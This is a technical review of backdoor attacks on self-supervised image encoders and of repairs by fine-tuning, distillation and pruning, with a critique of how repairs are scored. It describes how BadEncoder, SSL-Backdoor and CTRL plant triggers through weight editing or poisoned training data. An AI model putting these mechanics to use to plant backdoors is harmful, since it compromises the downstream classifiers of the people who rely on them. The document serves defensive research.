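# Removing backdoors from compromised self-supervised image encoders by fine-tuning, distillation and trigger unlearning

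## How an image encoder carries a backdoor, and what a repair has to work with

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, that other software can use in place of the pixels. Self-supervised learning trains the encoder on images without labels, which saves the cost of annotating them. Someone who wants to classify photographs of traffic signs can download a trained encoder and train a small downstream classifier on its embeddings, which takes fewer labelled examples than training a whole network.

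A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a model. The model behaves normally on ordinary images, but when an image contains a particular pattern, the trigger, the model gives an answer the attacker chose, the target class. Classifiers built on a backdoored encoder inherit the fault. Since 2021, researchers have looked for ways to remove it from the encoder without retraining the encoder from scratch. They have tried continuing the encoder's training on trusted images (fine-tuning), training another network to imitate it (distillation), and searching for the trigger to train away its effect (unlearning).

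### Pre-training without labels

Many of the encoders in this literature come from contrastive learning. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, a widely used version of it. SimCLR takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each one by random cropping, blurring and similar operations. The encoder turns each of the 2N views into a feature vector, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps that vector to a latent vector z. For two views i and j of the same image, the loss is

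$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1,\,k\neq i}^{2N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls as the two views of one image become more similar to each other and less similar to the views of other images. In a batch of 256 images, each view has one matching view and 510 non-matching ones.

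This calculation uses no labels. Even so, embeddings of images from the same class tend to cluster, as Feng, Tao and colleagues observe in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, so a downstream classifier only has to learn which class each cluster represents. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on SimCLR's features and reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, which matched a ResNet-50 trained with labels throughout.

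### Tampering with a finished encoder

An attacker with access to the encoder can edit its weights directly. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers both a dishonest provider and a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. The attacker needs a trigger, a set of unlabelled images, and at least one reference image of the target class, which can come from the Internet. The default trigger in the paper's experiments was a white 10-by-10-pixel square in the bottom right corner of a 32-by-32 image.

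The attacker starts from the clean weights and trains the encoder on three similarity objectives at once. The encoder must embed any image carrying the trigger close to the reference image, which creates the backdoor. It must keep the reference image's embedding close to the one the clean encoder gave it, so that a later classifier will still recognise the image. It must also keep the embeddings of ordinary images close to their old values, which hides the tampering.

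Jia and colleagues tried this on an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes), with a downstream classifier for STL-10, another ten-class photograph collection. The attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class, was 99.73%, compared with 10.38% for the clean encoder, which is about chance. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, from 76.14% to 76.18%. All three similarities were necessary. Without the requirement on ordinary images, accuracy dropped to 50%, the classifier no longer recognised the reference image, and the attack failed.

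That failure points to the attack's dependence on the later classifier. The attacker can send triggered images to a chosen place in the embedding space but can't control which label the classifier gives that place. Jia and colleagues tried three truck photographs as reference images. One gave a success rate of 99.73%, but the other two gave 11.64% and 0.23% because the classifier mislabeled them. Using all three together brought the rate back to 99.24%, so the weakness is easy to fix. The attack also worked on two encoders that companies had released, Google's ImageNet encoder and OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The success rate was above 98% on every task they tried.

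### Planting triggers in the training data

An attacker without access to the encoder can still plant a backdoor by poisoning its training images, which developers often collect from the web in quantities too large to inspect. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* with SSL-Backdoor, an attack that some later papers call BASSL. They pasted a small square patch at random positions on half the images of one class in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the data. They then pre-trained encoders on the poisoned dataset in the usual way and fitted a linear classifier to each with clean labelled images.

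The results were weaker than BadEncoder's. With a backdoored encoder from MoCo v2, a contrastive method related to SimCLR, the classifier wrongly put 461 of the 5,000 patched validation images in the target class, averaged over ten choices of class and patch, compared with 23 for a clean encoder. With BYOL, which pulls views of one image together without pushing other images away, the count rose from 15 for a clean encoder to 1,442, about 29% of the validation set.

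Saha and colleagues attribute the effect to the patch's rigidity. The patch looks almost the same in both views of an image, so detecting it is an easy way for the encoder to satisfy the loss. Because the patch occurs only on images of one class, the encoder associates it with that class. They also tested whether the association forms when one view contains the patch and the other does not. When they forced the patch into only one view, the count fell from 461 to 52, which is evidence against that explanation. The poisoning barely affected Jigsaw and RotNet, two older pre-training methods that do not compare views. This also fits the rigidity explanation, but those encoders reached only about 20% accuracy and may have been too weak to reveal a subtle association.

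Random cropping limits the patch attack, because many crops cut the patch off. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CTRL, an attack designed to survive cropping. CTRL separates an image's brightness from its colour, transforms the two colour channels into frequencies, strengthens a couple of frequency bands, and converts the result back. This adds a faint repeating pattern across the whole image, which any crop retains and people hardly notice because they are poor at seeing small colour differences. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and SimCLR as the training method, CTRL's success rate was 85.3%, against 33.2% for a randomly placed patch and 10.5% for a patch fixed in the corner. On ImageNet-100, CTRL's success rate was only 20.4%. An attacker can also plant a weak pattern in the training data and use a stronger one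 at test time. On CIFAR-10, increasing the test-time strength from 50 to 250 raised the success rate from 36% to 99%.

Li and colleagues also offer a small model of why contrastive training does the attacker's work. Suppose that the embedding of an image x with trigger r is a mixture, (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r), where f is the encoder and α is the trigger's weight. The similarity between two views of the triggered image, which training tries to raise, then breaks up into three parts:

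$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\mathsf T}f(x^+) \;+\; \alpha^2 f(r)^{\mathsf T}f(r^+) \;+\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^{\mathsf T}f(r^+) + f(r)^{\mathsf T}f(x^+)\right]$$

where the plus sign marks the other view. The bracket at the end multiplies trigger features by features of the target class, so raising the total draws the two together. Its weight vanishes when α is close to 0 or 1, and the experiments agree with this. As the authors strengthened the trigger, the share of target-class images among the nearest neighbours of triggered images climbed from 0 to 100% and then sank back to 0. The mixture is an approximation that holds only for some encoders, but it does predict the rise and fall.

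BadEncoder and CTRL are still standard test cases, for example in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025). Newer attacks exist, including one in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) that plants a backdoor that fine-tuning activates.

### From a triggered truck to the label "ship"

*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the attack with a photograph of a truck. The attacker has chosen "ship" as the target class and has backdoored the encoder by either route. A developer downloads the encoder and trains a classifier on its embeddings of clean labelled photographs. The encoder separates trucks from ships, so the classifier learns a sensible rule and labels an ordinary truck "truck". When someone adds the trigger to the same photograph, the encoder places it among the ships. The classifier receives only the embedding,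 not the pixels, so it outputs "ship", which is the correct label for that embedding.

Clean labels cannot prevent this because none of the developer's training images contains the trigger, so the encoder's faulty behaviour never affects the training loss and training has no error to correct. Feng and colleagues computed the average similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images. Without the trigger, the average was similar for a clean encoder (0.22) and a backdoored one (0.24). With the trigger on every image, it rose to 0.29 for the clean encoder and 0.99 for the backdoored one, which means that the backdoored encoder embedded a thousand different pictures almost identically.

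A backdoor can also survive when the developer trains the encoder along with the classifier. Li and colleagues found that the CTRL attack on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of 86.3% after they trained the classifier alone, and 71.7% after they trained the full model on clean labelled images.

### What the repairer has and lacks

Someone repairing the encoder before anyone builds on it has its weights and a small clean set of unlabelled images. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the clean set is 2,000 images, or 4% of the pre-training data. *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) allows the clean set to come from a different dataset than the encoder's training data. The assumption that these images are trustworthy is fairly mild, since a person can look through 2,000 images but not a billion.

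Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, assume that the repairer does not know the trigger, the share of poisoned training images or the target class. The repairer also does not know which tasks the encoder will later be used for. An encoder pre-trained on general photographs may later be used to read house numbers, and the attacker's target may be a digit that appears nowhere in the repairer's images.

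Training a replacement from scratch on clean data would remove the backdoor. But the original data are often unavailable, and if an attacker poisoned them, a replacement trained on them would be compromised too. Retraining can also take a lot of compute. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) puts the pre-training of DINO-B, a self-supervised encoder of moderate size, at about seven days on 16 GPUs, and *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) reports that DINOv3, released in 2025, learned from 1.7 billion images. Few people who download an encoder could train at that scale. Researchers test most repairs on small CIFAR-10 encoders, which are feasible to retrain, so the practical case for repair rests mainly on larger models.

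Most repairs for ordinary classifiers rely on labels. For each class, the detector Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that would push every image into that class. If one class needs a suspiciously small pattern, the classifier probably has a backdoor. This doesn't carry over directly to an encoder, which has no classes. MOTH, a repair method, also needs labels, both to recover the trigger and to train the classifier to label triggered images correctly. Pruning methods find and delete the neurons responsible for the backdoor, which does not obviously require labels. But Han, Song and colleagues argue that finding these neurons is impractical in encoders with hundreds of millions of parameters, and that pruning may damage useful features.

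One could build a downstream classifier and run Neural Cleanse on it, but the results are poor and somewhat inconsistent. Neural Cleanse flags a classifier when its anomaly index exceeds 2. Feng and colleagues got an index of 2.18 on a classifier for SVHN, a set of house-number images that contained the attacker's target, and 1.23 and 1.49 on two classifiers for other tasks built on the same encoder. Jia and colleagues had earlier got 1.34 on a very similar SVHN classifier with the same target digit. Zheng and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected SSL-Backdoor only when the classifier's task was the encoder's own pre-training set, and then only barely, at 2.05. It missed CTRL on all three tasks. At best, then, the detector works when the repairer already knows which task the attacker was targeting.

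CTRL also hampers methods that expect triggered images to stand apart from genuine ones. Li and colleagues tested SCAn, a detector that looks for statistical irregularities in the embeddings, at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. It found 97% of triggered images when the victim was an ordinary classifier with a patch backdoor, but 28% when the victim was an encoder under CTRL, whose training had mixed the triggered images in with the target class. A repairer without labels is left with the geometry of the embeddings. Feng and colleagues exploit the figure of 0.99 by searching for a small pattern that makes the embeddings of unrelated images nearly the same, which requires neither a class nor a classifier.

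## How a repair is scored

An encoder outputs vectors, not labels, so it has no error rate of its own. Researchers score a repaired encoder by testing a downstream classifier built on it, both on ordinary images and on the same images with the trigger added.

### Accuracy and attack success rate

Take n test images x₁ to xₙ with true labels y₁ to yₙ, a classifier f, a trigger Δ and a target class t. In their study of distillation, Han, Song and colleagues define accuracy (ACC) and attack success rate (ASR) as

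$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]\qquad\qquad \mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i\oplus\Delta)=t]$$

where ⊕ means adding the trigger to the image, and 𝟙 is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A good repair keeps ACC high and brings ASR down.

Both sums run over every test image, including images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "truck", a classifier that ignores the trigger and makes no mistakes will label every triggered truck "truck", and the formula counts each of those correct answers as a successful attack. To separate the two, let π be the target class's share of the test set, r the fraction of triggered target-class images that the classifier still labels correctly, and q the fraction of all other triggered images that it puts in the target class. Then

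$$\mathrm{ASR}=\pi r+(1-\pi)q$$

The backdoor shows up in q. A perfect classifier has r = 1 and q = 0, so its ASR is π.

Saha and colleagues avoided this problem by counting false positives, which are images of other classes that the classifier puts in the target class. Each of the 100 classes has 50 validation images, so the count can run from 0 to 4,950. In practice it never reaches 0, because the classifier also makes ordinary mistakes. With a clean MoCo v2 encoder, the classifier got 47% of patched images right. Spreading its roughly 2,650 errors evenly over 100 classes would put about 27 in each, close to the average count of 23. The count also varies widely by target class. With a clean BYOL encoder, it was 3 for "pirate ship" and 126 for "vacuum cleaner".

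The count also depends on the classifier. When Saha and colleagues trained the classifier on 10% of the labelled images instead of 1%, the average count for backdoored MoCo v2 encoders rose from 461 to 606, and for BYOL from 1,442 to 1,872. A better classifier made the same attack look stronger, so scores from papers that train their classifiers differently are hard to compare.

### How low the attack success rate can go

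Most repair papers use ASR and test on STL-10, SVHN and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. BadEncoder's default targets are the truck on STL-10 (800 of 8,000 test images), the digit one on SVHN (5,099 of 26,032) and the priority sign on GTSRB (690 of 12,630). A classifier that labelled every image correctly would therefore have an ASR of 10.0% on STL-10, 19.6% on SVHN and 5.5% on GTSRB.

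Jia and colleagues also measured the floor by showing triggered images to classifiers built on clean encoders. The table compares those measurements with the ASR that remained after two repairs of BadEncoder, both of which used distillation. Han, Song and colleagues used a student that had already had some training on clean images, while MIMIC, by Han, Sun and colleagues, starts with a student that has random weights. All the encoders were trained on CIFAR-10, and the comparison assumes that both repair studies kept BadEncoder's default targets.

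| Test set | Target class's share (%) | ASR, clean encoder (%) | ASR, distilled student (%) | ASR, MIMIC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10.0 | 10.38 | 12.23 | 8.86 |
| GTSRB | 5.5 | 2.79 | 5.06 | 1.36 |
| SVHN | 19.6 | 37.53 | 28.53 | 12.31 |

An ASR of 12.23% on STL-10 can mean that little of the backdoor is left. The ASR includes triggered images of trucks, the attack's target class, so if the classifier still recognises trucks, it mislabels only about 2.5% of the other triggered images as trucks.

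ASR on SVHN is harder to interpret. The distilled student's 28.53% is well above the target class's share but below the 37.53% of an encoder that never had a backdoor. Jia and colleagues attribute clean encoders' high ASR to "one" being the most common digit, which accounts for about half of it. The rest may come from the white square, or from a weak classifier that predicts common digits when its confidence is low. ASR also varies a good deal between clean encoders, from 46.11% for one pre-trained on STL-10 to 32.28% for Google's ImageNet encoder and 20.79% for CLIP. Jia and colleagues also built a classifier from CLIP without labelled images, by matching each image to short text descriptions of the digits. Its accuracy on SVHN was 11.73%, and its ASR with "zero" as the target was 53.55%, again without a backdoor.

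Han, Sun and colleagues note that some of MIMIC's remaining ASRs, of roughly 10 to 20%, are about what a clean classifier would give. But their tables don't list the clean classifier's ASR for each task, so readers can't subtract it.

An ASR below the floor can also be misleading. Every triggered priority sign that the classifier labels correctly adds to the ASR, so r can be at most ASR divided by π. For MIMIC on GTSRB this is 1.36 / 5.46, or about 25%. The classifier therefore mislabels at least three quarters of the priority signs that carry the trigger, although its accuracy on ordinary images is 81.33%. The corresponding limit on r for the clean encoder is 51%. The white square covers a tenth of the image and may hide part of the sign. Whether or not it does, the ASR on GTSRB is low partly because the classifier mislabels triggered priority signs.

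### The balanced score

Han, Song and colleagues combine the two measures into one number, the balanced score, with ACC and ASR written as fractions:

$$\mathrm{BS}=0.5\cdot\mathrm{ACC}+0.5\cdot\log_2(2-\mathrm{ASR})$$

The logarithm is 0 when every attack succeeds and 1 when none does, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Their encoders attacked with BadEncoder average 75.92% ACC and 99.17% ASR, which gives a logarithm of about 0.01 and a score of 0.39. The distilled student, at 68.81% ACC and 15.27% ASR, scores 0.79, with about 0.34 from ACC and 0.44 from the logarithm.

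If an encoder's embeddings carry no information, the classifier guesses among ten classes. ACC and ASR are then both 10%, and the score is 0.05 + 0.46, or 0.51. A classifier that gives every image the same label, other than the attacker's target, scores slightly higher at 0.55 because its ASR is 0. Both score far above the undefended encoder, though neither is usable. The score can in principle range from 0 to 1, but a repair that destroys the encoder already scores above 0.5.

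This has happened in practice. When Han, Song and colleagues compared loss functions for distillation, the lowest ASR was 0.20%, on GTSRB after the SSL-Backdoor attack, but that classifier's accuracy had fallen from 78.96% to 12.88%. Its balanced score would be 0.56.

The logarithm also gives more weight to the early stages of a repair than to the later ones. Cutting the ASR from 100% to 90% adds 0.069 to the score, as much as 14 points of accuracy would, while cutting it from 20% to 10% adds 0.039. This is odd, because an attack that works nine times in ten is almost as dangerous as one that always works, and a repair becomes useful only when the ASR is low. Han, Song and colleagues use the score to choose between ways of initialising the student, which average 0.79, 0.77 and 0.76. A gap of 0.02 is equivalent to four points of accuracy, which is small given how much the SVHN floor varies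 between clean encoders.

### Why SVHN is a doubtful test

Repair usually lowers accuracy on STL-10 and GTSRB, as expected when it changes an encoder that already worked on ordinary images. On SVHN, accuracy often rises. MIMIC raised it from 68.71% to 75.32%, and one of Han, Song and colleagues' student encoders, trained from random weights to imitate a pruned copy of the suspect encoder, raised it from 69.32% to 80.32%.

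SVHN accuracy alone is a misleading measure of a repair, because the BadEncoder attack raised it and fine-tuning on clean images lowered it again. Jia and colleagues got 58.50% on SVHN with a clean encoder and about 69% with a backdoored one, whichever of the three tasks the attacker was targeting. They suspect that the attack's extra training gave the encoder better features for noisy images like SVHN's, many of which show other digits beside the one to be read. In Han, Sun and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on clean images lowered SVHN accuracy from 68.71% to 55.12%, close to the 57.01% they report for a clean encoder.

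The student that reached 80.32% on house numbers is the clearest example of a gain that does not indicate a better general-purpose encoder. The same recipe cut accuracy from 82.27% to 45.24% on GTSRB's traffic signs and from 76.18% to 66.83% on STL-10. Training on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles may teach an encoder to ignore the small differences in stroke that distinguish digits, while a less thoroughly trained network stays more sensitive to them. This could explain the gain, but none of these studies tests it.

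Gains on SVHN can also hide accuracy losses on other tasks when results are averaged. Han, Sun and colleagues report that MIMIC loses no accuracy against BadEncoder, because the mean over six combinations of pre-training set and task goes from 76.30% to 76.77%. Two of the six use SVHN as the task. Over the other four, the mean falls from 81.45% to 78.64%, a small loss of 2.8 points.

They also tested MIMIC on clean encoders, which is useful because a repairer often can't tell whether an encoder has a backdoor. SVHN accuracy rose from 57.01% to 75.32%, while STL-10 and GTSRB accuracy fell slightly, to 72.22% and 81.33%. All three final figures match those for the backdoored encoders to the second decimal. Separate training runs with different teachers are unlikely to produce such a match, so the two sets of results are probably not independent.

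### Missing comparisons

Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the classifier assigns triggered images to the target class, but not how often it labels them correctly. Accuracy on triggered images, scored against their true labels, measures that directly. Saha and colleagues report it, but Jia and colleagues and the two distillation papers do not.

The choice of metric can change the verdict on a repair. Saha and colleagues distilled backdoored MoCo v2 encoders using clean images amounting to 25%, 10% or 5% of ImageNet-100. Before the repair, accuracy was 50.1% on ordinary images and 31.8% on triggered ones, with 1,683 false positives. Distillation with the 5% set cut false positives to 54 but left accuracy at 32.1% on ordinary images and 29.4% on triggered ones. The small gap between these accuracies confirms that the backdoor was gone, since a clean encoder has a similar gap (49.9%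 against 47.0%). However, the repair reduced the encoder's general ability so much that the classifier got fewer triggered images right than it did under attack. With the 25% set, accuracy on triggered images rose to 42.0%, a real improvement.

Accuracy on triggered images also reflects misclassifications into classes other than the target. Saha and colleagues attacked an encoder trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, with "Rottweiler" as the target. The classifier labeled many patched images as Doberman, schipperke and other dogs. Accuracy on patched images was 5.6 points lower than with a clean encoder, a loss of about 2,800 correct predictions on the 50,000 validation images, while false positives for Rottweiler rose by only 961. In another experiment, they put the patch on random images from all classes, so there was no target class and an ASR could not be computed. Accuracy on patched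 images still fell, from 46.6% with a clean encoder to 41.7%.

Han, Song and colleagues report the accuracy and ASR of BadEncoder encoders before repair on three tasks, and all six numbers match Jia and colleagues' published figures to the second decimal. Yet Han, Song and colleagues describe different training, with 300 epochs of pre-training instead of 1,000 and a classifier learning rate ten times higher. The most likely explanation is that they took the "before" figures from the earlier paper. If so, the accuracy loss they report from repair also includes any change in accuracy caused by the different set-up.

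The most useful missing baseline is an encoder trained from random weights on the clean set alone. It cannot inherit the backdoor, and the repairer already has everything needed to train it. If a repaired encoder is no more accurate than this baseline, the compromised encoder was not worth repairing. The baseline matters most for distillation into a new network, because the student learns from the clean images as well as from its teacher. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 44.6% to 38.3% and then 32.1% as the clean set shrank. Without the baseline, we can't tell how much of each figure came from the teacher.

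Neither Saha and colleagues nor Han, Sun and colleagues report results for an encoder trained only on the clean images. Han, Song and colleagues train one, since their best student starts with contrastive training on those images (5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 pictures), but they report its scores only after distillation.

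## Fine-tuning the encoder on clean images

The least resource-intensive repair is to continue training the compromised encoder on trusted images. Fine-tuning without labels uses the same kind of loss that produced the encoder, so it requires only the encoder's weights and the clean images. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) argues for fine-tuning in general, noting that more elaborate defences can require powerful computers and can harm a model without removing the backdoor. Its example is Activation Clustering, which uses a network's internal activations to look for poisoned images. On a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, that defence failed to remove the backdoor and cut accuracy from 67.2% to 58.2%.

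### The procedure

The repairer starts from the backdoored weights. SimCLR applies its loss to the output of the projection head, so if the publisher released only the encoder, the repairer must attach a new head. For each batch of clean images, the training program computes the contrastive loss and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. With 2,000 images and a batch size of 256, one epoch (a full pass through the images) takes eight batches, compared with 196 for the whole CIFAR-10 training set. After the last epoch, the repairer freezes the encoder, and someone trains a classifier on its embeddings. Han, Song and colleagues used a classifier with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 neurons, and trained it for 500 epochs.

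It is hard to know when to stop fine-tuning, because the repairer can't measure ASR without the trigger or accuracy without labels. The only number available is the contrastive loss on the clean set, which can keep falling while the encoder merely learns to tell those 2,000 images apart. Choosing the learning rate is hard for the same reason. Neither Han, Sun and colleagues nor Han, Song and colleagues report the learning rate or number of epochs they used for fine-tuning, so a repairer can't copy their settings.

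Fine-tuning is fast. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, who propose a different repair in *SSLDefender*, timed it on CIFAR-10 with a desktop graphics card. Fine-tuning for 100 epochs took 57 seconds, compared with 27 minutes for 100 epochs of retraining.

### Why clean images weaken the backdoor

It is not obvious that this should work, because clean images do not contain the trigger. Take one unit inside the encoder. It receives a vector h from the layer below, computes a = max(0, wᵀh), and passes a to the next layer, where a weight v multiplies it. If g is the derivative of the loss L with respect to the next layer's input, the gradients that training uses are

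$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=g\,a\qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=g\,v\,\mathbb{1}[w^{\mathsf T}h>0]\,h$$

Both are zero when the unit does not fire. If the backdoor consisted entirely of units that never fire on clean images, fine-tuning would leave it unchanged except for any weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Han, Sun and colleagues argue that backdoor units are dormant in this way. They compared heat maps of the image regions that drive the output of a clean encoder and a backdoored one, and found that the backdoored encoder behaved normally on clean images. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports a similar problem in backdoored models in general. Plain fine-tuning works poorly when clean data are scarce, it argues, because the neurons behind the backdoor stay stuck in a local minimum,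 a setting of the weights that small adjustments cannot improve.

Yet fine-tuning greatly reduces the ASR of backdoored encoders, so either the dormancy is incomplete or it matters less than the argument suggests. Some evidence suggests that it is incomplete. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) examined encoders that had learned a backdoor from poisoned images, and counted how many of each clean target-class image's nearest neighbours in the embedding space were poisoned. With a MoCo encoder on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned images, and roughly the same share came from the target class itself. In backdoored supervised classifiers, poisoned images were about as rare among the neighbours as images of any unrelated class.

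The researchers also cut a SimCLR encoder off at four depths and trained a classifier on each output. From an early block of layers to the last, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 72.1%, 79.3% and 83.1%, while ASR rose from 15.2% to 54.2%, 82.3% and 86.4%. The layers that refine ordinary features therefore also build up the response to the trigger, and training on clean images will disturb both. Removing the backdoor may require damaging useful features. These results come from an encoder pre-trained on poisoned data and may not hold for BadEncoder, which alters a finished encoder.

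Fine-tuning might also stop the attack even if some units stay dormant. The attack succeeds only if triggered images land where a later classifier puts the target class, and Jia and colleagues' two failed reference photographs showed how easily BadEncoder can miss. Fine-tuning moves the embeddings of ordinary trucks, while dormant units may keep sending triggered images to roughly the old place. The attack would then fail although the encoder still responds to the trigger. Neither of the two studies by Han and colleagues measured where triggered images end up after fine-tuning, so this is a guess. If it is right, an encoder with a low ASR after fine-tuning could still have a fault that makes triggered images hard to classify correctly.

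### Results and the cost of forgetting

Han, Sun and colleagues pre-trained encoders on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, fine-tuned them on 2,000 clean images, and tested each on three tasks. Against BadEncoder, the average ASR fell from 97.67% to 17.54%, and accuracy fell from 76.30% to 68.17%. Han, Song and colleagues used 2,500 images, 5% of CIFAR-10, and obtained similar results: ASR fell from 99.17% to 21.60% and accuracy from 75.92% to 68.03%. They measured these results before using the fine-tuned encoders as teachers for distillation. The two papers share six authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

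Han, Sun and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from earlier data as it trains on new data. The clean images come from the same source as the pre-training images, but there are far fewer of them. An encoder can learn to separate just 2,000 images using features that are useless for other images, and the loss does not preserve the features the encoder no longer needs.

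The average probably exaggerates the forgetting. In Han, Sun and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on SVHN fell by 11.4 points, partly because fine-tuning removed the unexplained gain that BadEncoder brings on this task. The mean loss on the other four combinations of encoder and task was 6.5 points.

Much of the remaining ASR does not come from the backdoor either. For the three tasks built on CIFAR-10 encoders, ASR after fine-tuning averages 18.8% in Han, Sun and colleagues' results. Jia and colleagues' clean encoders average 16.9% on the same tasks, assuming the same target classes. STL-10 is the exception, at 17.71% after fine-tuning against 10.38% for a clean encoder. Even if the classifier labelled every triggered truck correctly, it must also have labelled at least 8.6% of the other triggered images "truck". In Han, Song and colleagues' results, where ASR on STL-10 was 22.51%, that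 minimum is 13.9%. So some of the backdoor survives fine-tuning, but its effect is much smaller than the average ASR.

Fine-tuning reduces accuracy less after SSL-Backdoor than after BadEncoder. Both studies strengthened SSL-Backdoor by putting triggers on more than half of the target class. In Han, Sun and colleagues' study, fine-tuning then lowered ASR from 50.68% to 16.94% and accuracy from 72.92% to 70.37%. In Han, Song and colleagues' study, it lowered ASR from 62.01% to 13.91% and accuracy from 72.83% to 69.81%. SVHN does not explain the difference between the attacks, because without it Han, Sun and colleagues' accuracy loss is 1.3 points after SSL-Backdoor and 6.5 after BadEncoder. A more likely reason is that an encoder poisoned through its data has just finished minimising a contrastive loss, so more of the same training changes it little. BadEncoder ends with training on different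 objectives, so returning to the contrastive loss may change the encoder more.

### A study in which fine-tuning ruins the encoder

Zhang and colleagues report a very different outcome. Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 encoder attacked with BadEncoder reduced ASR from 98.99% to 13.32%, but it also reduced accuracy from 83.20% to 50.17%. The classifier's task in that test was apparently CIFAR-10 itself. They also tested CIFAR-10 encoders on the three tasks that the other studies used, which allows a closer comparison. All the encoders in the table had an ASR above 98% before fine-tuning.

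| Study | STL-10 accuracy (%) | STL-10 ASR after (%) | SVHN accuracy (%) | SVHN ASR after (%) | GTSRB accuracy (%) | GTSRB ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han, Sun and colleagues | 75.98 → 65.74 | 17.71 | 68.71 → 55.12 | 33.77 | 83.37 → 77.04 | 5.00 |
| Han, Song and colleagues | 76.18 → 68.86 | 22.51 | 69.32 → 56.99 | 37.06 | 82.27 → 78.25 | 5.23 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 77.58 → 61.78 | 10.67 | 71.22 → 49.25 | 14.18 | 82.00 → 44.78 | 0.08 |

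The encoders were almost equally good before fine-tuning, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning or from the classifiers. Accuracy on GTSRB fell by 37 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but it was the task where accuracy fell least in the other two experiments.

One difference is that Han, Song and colleagues worked with SimCLR, while Zhang and colleagues adapted fine-tuning to BYOL. BYOL trains an encoder to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, using a small extra network. If the repairer has to start that network from random weights, its early errors could disturb the encoder, and BYOL's loss, which never pushes the representations of different images apart, would do little to keep them distinct. But BYOL encoders are not always this fragile, since accuracy fell only from 75.63% to 73.42% when Han, Song and colleagues distilled one.

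The clean set may also have been smaller. Zhang and colleagues drew 5% of the clean data from the test set. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so that would be 500 images, or fewer than two batches of 256, though their wording could also mean a larger number. As a rough check, their timings were about 0.57 seconds for an epoch of fine-tuning and about 16 seconds for an epoch of retraining. If retraining used all 50,000 training images and each image took the same time in both, fine-tuning used at most about 1,800 images per epoch. The number was probably lower, since starting an epoch also takes time.

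The training settings are another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues ran each rival method with the default settings from its original paper. Those papers mostly dealt with labelled data, and a learning rate that suits labelled fine-tuning may be much too high for contrastive training on a few hundred images.

Zhang and colleagues' own method suggests that gentler fine-tuning was possible. It uses a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored encoder as a teacher. In one experiment, they trained the student only to match this teacher on clean images. Accuracy fell from 80.98% to 79.11%, and ASR was still 65.27%. If the teacher had been as poor as the fine-tuned encoder in their comparison, the student should have lost far more accuracy, unless it hardly changed at all. Most likely they fine-tuned the teacher more lightly than that encoder.

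Zhang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning varied a lot from run to run, and they give a standard deviation over five runs for every figure. At least some of these deviations must be wrong. The fine-tuned encoder's ASR on GTSRB is given as 0.08% with a standard deviation of 2.33, but five non-negative percentages that average 0.08 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.18. The twelve deviations for SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR-10 also reappear in the same order for a different attack on Tiny-ImageNet. The averages may still be right, but these problems make the 33-point loss weak evidence against fine-tuning. The loss of about eight points in the other two studies is the better estimate for now.

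### Removing units as well

If some neurons matter only to the backdoor, a repairer could delete them before fine-tuning. Fine-pruning measures each neuron's average activation on clean images and removes the least active neurons first, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them. For an ordinary classifier, pruning stops when accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as 5%.

The ranking requires no labels, so it can be applied directly to an encoder. But the stopping rule depends on accuracy, so Han, Song and colleagues replaced it with a predefined threshold, whose value they don't give. They also say they remove the most active neurons, which is the reverse of the original method. This is probably a slip, since removing those neurons would likely have hurt accuracy more than their figures show.

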